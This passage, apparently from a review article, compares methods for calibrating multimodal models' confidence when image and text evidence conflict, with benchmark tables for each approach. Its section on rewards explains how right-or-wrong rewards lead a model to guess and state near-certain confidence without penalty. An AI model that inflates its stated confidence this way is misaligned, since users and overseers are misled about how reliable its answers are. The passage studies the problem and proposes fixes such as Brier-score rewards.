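where τ sets how quickly agreement falls as the two move apart. A fitted formula then combines five inputs: the log-odds of the token probability, of the stated confidence and of the agreement, the lead of the top answer over the second, and how concentrated the answer probabilities are. No input can have a negative weight, so a stronger signal never lowers the result. Finally, the method shifts all the log-odds by the same amount to make mean confidence equal accuracy.

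The table gives results for three open models on MMMU-Pro, the hardest of the six benchmarks for most models.

| Model | ECE: token / stated / combined | AUROC: token / stated / combined |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.514 / 0.419 / 0.024 | 0.50 / 0.70 / 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.265 / 0.372 / 0.085 | 0.44 / 0.58 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.355 / 0.477 / 0.106 | 0.57 / 0.72 / 0.72 |

The combination greatly improved calibration, but for two of the models it ranked answers less well than stated confidence alone did. Calibration also improved on most of the other benchmarks, while changes in ranking were small or inconsistent.

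The fitted formula also worked on new questions from the same benchmarks, but those questions were not a test set of conflicting evidence. The final shift is a particular problem for conflicting cases, because setting it requires knowing the accuracy on those cases. If they are harder than the cases used to set the shift, they will remain overconfident. Agreement between the signals also can't help when both give a wrong answer close to 100% confidence.

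A tester can instead treat disagreement between two signals as a warning. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) presents a text-only tool that estimates the risk that a post or article is misinformation. GPT-4o mini scores each text on 19 features, such as emotional language and internal contradictions, and a fitted formula turns the scores into a risk index. One of these features, the model's direct judgement of whether the text is misleading, also serves as a second signal.

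On 153 test texts, the tool was right about 81% of the time when the two signals agreed and 71% when they diverged. They diverged on only 31 texts, so the difference could easily be chance. The signals also overlap, because the direct judgement feeds into the risk index. The index was a better warning of errors than disagreement was. The tool was wrong on about 41% of texts with a middling index, between 35 and 64, and 16% of the rest. The tool includes disagreement in a separate "caution index" but doesn't use it to change the estimated risk.

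### Telling the model to look for contradictions

Changing the instructions needs no access to the model's internals, but it can change the verdicts as well as the confidence. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that assume something false about an image, such as "What color is the ball?" when there is no ball. The instruction asked the model to check whether the image contained the information mentioned before answering.

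*CAER* retested the instruction on newer models and paired each question containing a false assumption with an ordinary question about the same image. The table shows the share of correct responses. A response to a question with a false assumption counts as correct if it corrects the assumption.

| Model | False assumption, no instruction (%) | False assumption, with instruction (%) | Ordinary, no instruction (%) | Ordinary, with instruction (%) |
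|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 22.4 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-OV1.5-8B | 24.6 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-OV2-8B | 18.4 | 41.5 | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.4 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.4 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 72.9 |

The instruction made every model more accurate on questions with false assumptions but less accurate on ordinary questions, so whether it is worth using depends on how common conflicts are. From these figures, it raises total accuracy for InternVL3 and LLaVA-OV1.5 if more than about 16% of questions contain a false assumption, and for Ministral if more than 43% do. In a stream of insurance claims where 5% have a real conflict, the instruction would make all six models less accurate.

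The benefit did not carry over to a second dataset, in which models judged whether a claim matched an agricultural photograph. The instruction lowered accuracy on mismatched claims for four models, left it unchanged for one and raised it by one point for the sixth. Most models became more willing to accept claims, which is the opposite of over-correction. The task already required models to judge consistency, so a reminder to check it added little.

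The instruction can also make small models perform worse. In Zhang and colleagues' original test, the instruction raised the share of responses that accepted a false assumption from 41% to 60% for Qwen2-VL-2B, but lowered it from 48% to 37% for the 7B version. As with the instruction to count each source once, a tester has to try the wording on the model in question. Neither study measured confidence, so it is unknown whether a model that still accepts a false assumption after "checking" becomes more confident in it.

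### Comparing predictions while the model answers

With access to the raw scores, a tester can change how the model chooses each token, a step called decoding. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, apply conflict-aware decoding to questions about videos with sound. The model produces four sets of scores for the next token: from audio and video together, from audio alone, from video alone and from the question alone. An existing method already combines these according to how much each modality matters for the question. Conflict-aware decoding adds a conflict score:

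*C* = *g* × [*D*(audio, video) + *D*(joint, average)] / 2.

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two predictions, "joint" is the prediction from audio and video together, and "average" is a weighted average of the audio-only and video-only predictions. The factor *g* is close to 1 when both modalities matter equally and falls when only one matters.

The joint prediction can be right even when *C* is high. On 800 questions, it was wrong in 4.5% of the cases where both single-modality predictions were right, but right in 8.7% of the cases where both were wrong. The method therefore also compares the three predictions. Suppose the question is whether a dog is barking, the video shows an open-mouthed dog and the soundtrack contains only traffic. If the joint prediction follows the video and is "yes", but the audio is more relevant and the audio-only prediction is a clear "no", the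 method moves weight from the joint prediction to the single-modality ones. If all three predictions agree, it changes nothing.

Together, the existing method and the conflict check raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 70.9% to 85.0% on one benchmark and from 76.1% to 84.1% on another. Most of the gain came from the existing method, which reached 80.6% and 81.2% alone. Across four models, the conflict check added 1 to 4 points on each benchmark. It needed no retraining and also helped slightly on two general video benchmarks, but its settings had to be tuned by hand.

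The prompt stays the same, but the model has to process four versions of the input. Deng and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration, and the token probability from the combined scores should be interpreted with care. The weights of the four sets add up to 4, so if each set gave "yes" a probability of 0.80, the combined scores would give it 0.996. This doesn't change which token ranks highest, but it would badly inflate the confidence. *C* might be more useful for calibration. It averaged 0.100 on wrong answers and 0.033 on right ones, so it could serve as a conflict flag.

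Pan and colleagues intervene further inside the model. They found 30 attention units, out of more than 1,000, that strongly influence whether the answer follows the image or the text, and shifted these units' attention towards the modality they wanted the model to follow. When the image and text conflicted, their Qwen3 model gave the image's answer 47% of the time with no intervention, 61% when told to trust the image and 80% with the attention shift. They needed only 10 samples to find the units, and shifting the same units also worked on three other conflict benchmarks. However, someone must know which modality to trust, and in that case removing the other may work just as well. This study, too, measured only the model's answers.

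### Rewards that encourage guessing

Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-reward responses more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right then earns an average reward of 0.3, while "uncertain" earns 0. Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so the model is not penalized for attaching a confidence of 0.99 to every guess.

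The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, which makes it a proper scoring rule. Subtracting it changes the reward to

reward = *a* − (*c* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*².

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals the probability *p* of being right, where it is *p*². On cases where a model is right 55% of the time, stating 0.55 earns an average of 0.30, while stating 0.95 earns only 0.14. A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right can still earn an average of 0.09, so the new reward makes guesses less confident but doesn't make "uncertain" the better choice unless that answer has a reward of its own. The model must also be able to distinguish conflicting cases from the rest. Otherwise, it can do no better than state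 its average accuracy across all cases.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) builds on this reward. The model describes the image and gives a visual confidence *v*, then reasons and gives a reasoning confidence *r*. The combined confidence is 2*vr*/(*v* + *r*), which is closer to the lower value than to the higher one. If *v* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60.

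Nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues rewarded the model when its visual confidence matched a score used in place of labels. This score rises when masking most of the image strongly changes the model's predictions, and when the model assigns high probability to the words of its description. They trained on 12,000 examples and tested on 13 benchmarks. The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-4B.

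| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 0.421 | 0.52 |
| Brier reward, one confidence | 70.4 | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| Brier reward, two confidences | 70.1 | 0.164 | 0.68 |
| Two confidences and the visual reward | 71.5 | 0.121 | 0.75 |
| Full method | 72.7 | 0.098 | 0.76 |

The Brier reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Separating the confidences made almost no difference until the visual confidence had its own reward. The full method also penalises uncertain parts of the description more heavily when the answer is wrong.

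The gains carried over unevenly to other kinds of question. On MMMU-Pro, the error fell from 0.474 to 0.335, which is still poor. On a set of common-sense questions, Xiao and colleagues report that it fell from 0.112 to 0.017, but 0.112 was the error under a rival training method. The untrained model's error was already 0.022.

They also removed the images from one benchmark without changing the questions. The trained model's mean confidence fell to 0.22, compared with 0.70 for the untrained model. This result is useful for cases where evidence is missing, but they did not test conflicting evidence. Yang and colleagues found that the trained model's confidence barely depends on its own description of the image, so its confidence may stay high when that description contradicts a text.

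### Training on conflicts

Zhang and colleagues did train on conflicts, using their questions with false assumptions. They compared the checking instruction with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce reference answers, and with reinforcement learning, in which the reward was +1 if a response matched the reference in meaning and −1 otherwise. The table gives the share of responses that accepted the false assumption.

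| Model | No change (%) | Instruction (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning did best but was less stable. Results varied between training runs by 2 to 5 points for most models and by 18 points for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP began to produce long, repetitive text, so its lower rate in the last column is not a real improvement.

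All the test questions contained a false assumption, so a model could have done well by objecting to everything. Zhang and colleagues checked for wider damage on nine general benchmarks and found little change for Qwen2-VL-7B or LLaVA-v1.5, but large losses for InstructBLIP. In *CAER*, which checks this more directly with paired questions, fine-tuning raised all six models' accuracy on questions with false assumptions to between 85% and 91%, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions by 4 to 9 points.

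*CAER*'s method shows how false alarms can reduce accuracy. It trains a conflict detector that sends each question down one of two paths, one for supported text and one for contradicted text, without changing the underlying model. It corrected 81–83% of the false assumptions, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 5 to 18 points. *CAER* describes this drop as slight and attributes it mainly to faulty conflict labels. A wrong flag in a recalibration formula would do less harm, because it would lower the confidence without changing the verdict.

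Neither study of training on conflicts recorded confidence, and Zhang and colleagues' reward doesn't encourage a model to state it accurately. A model could be trained on their questions with the Brier reward, provided the training set also included ordinary questions. The model would then have to learn when a conflict justifies lower confidence. Testing it on conflicts from another source would show whether it had learned more than to recognize the wording of false assumptions.
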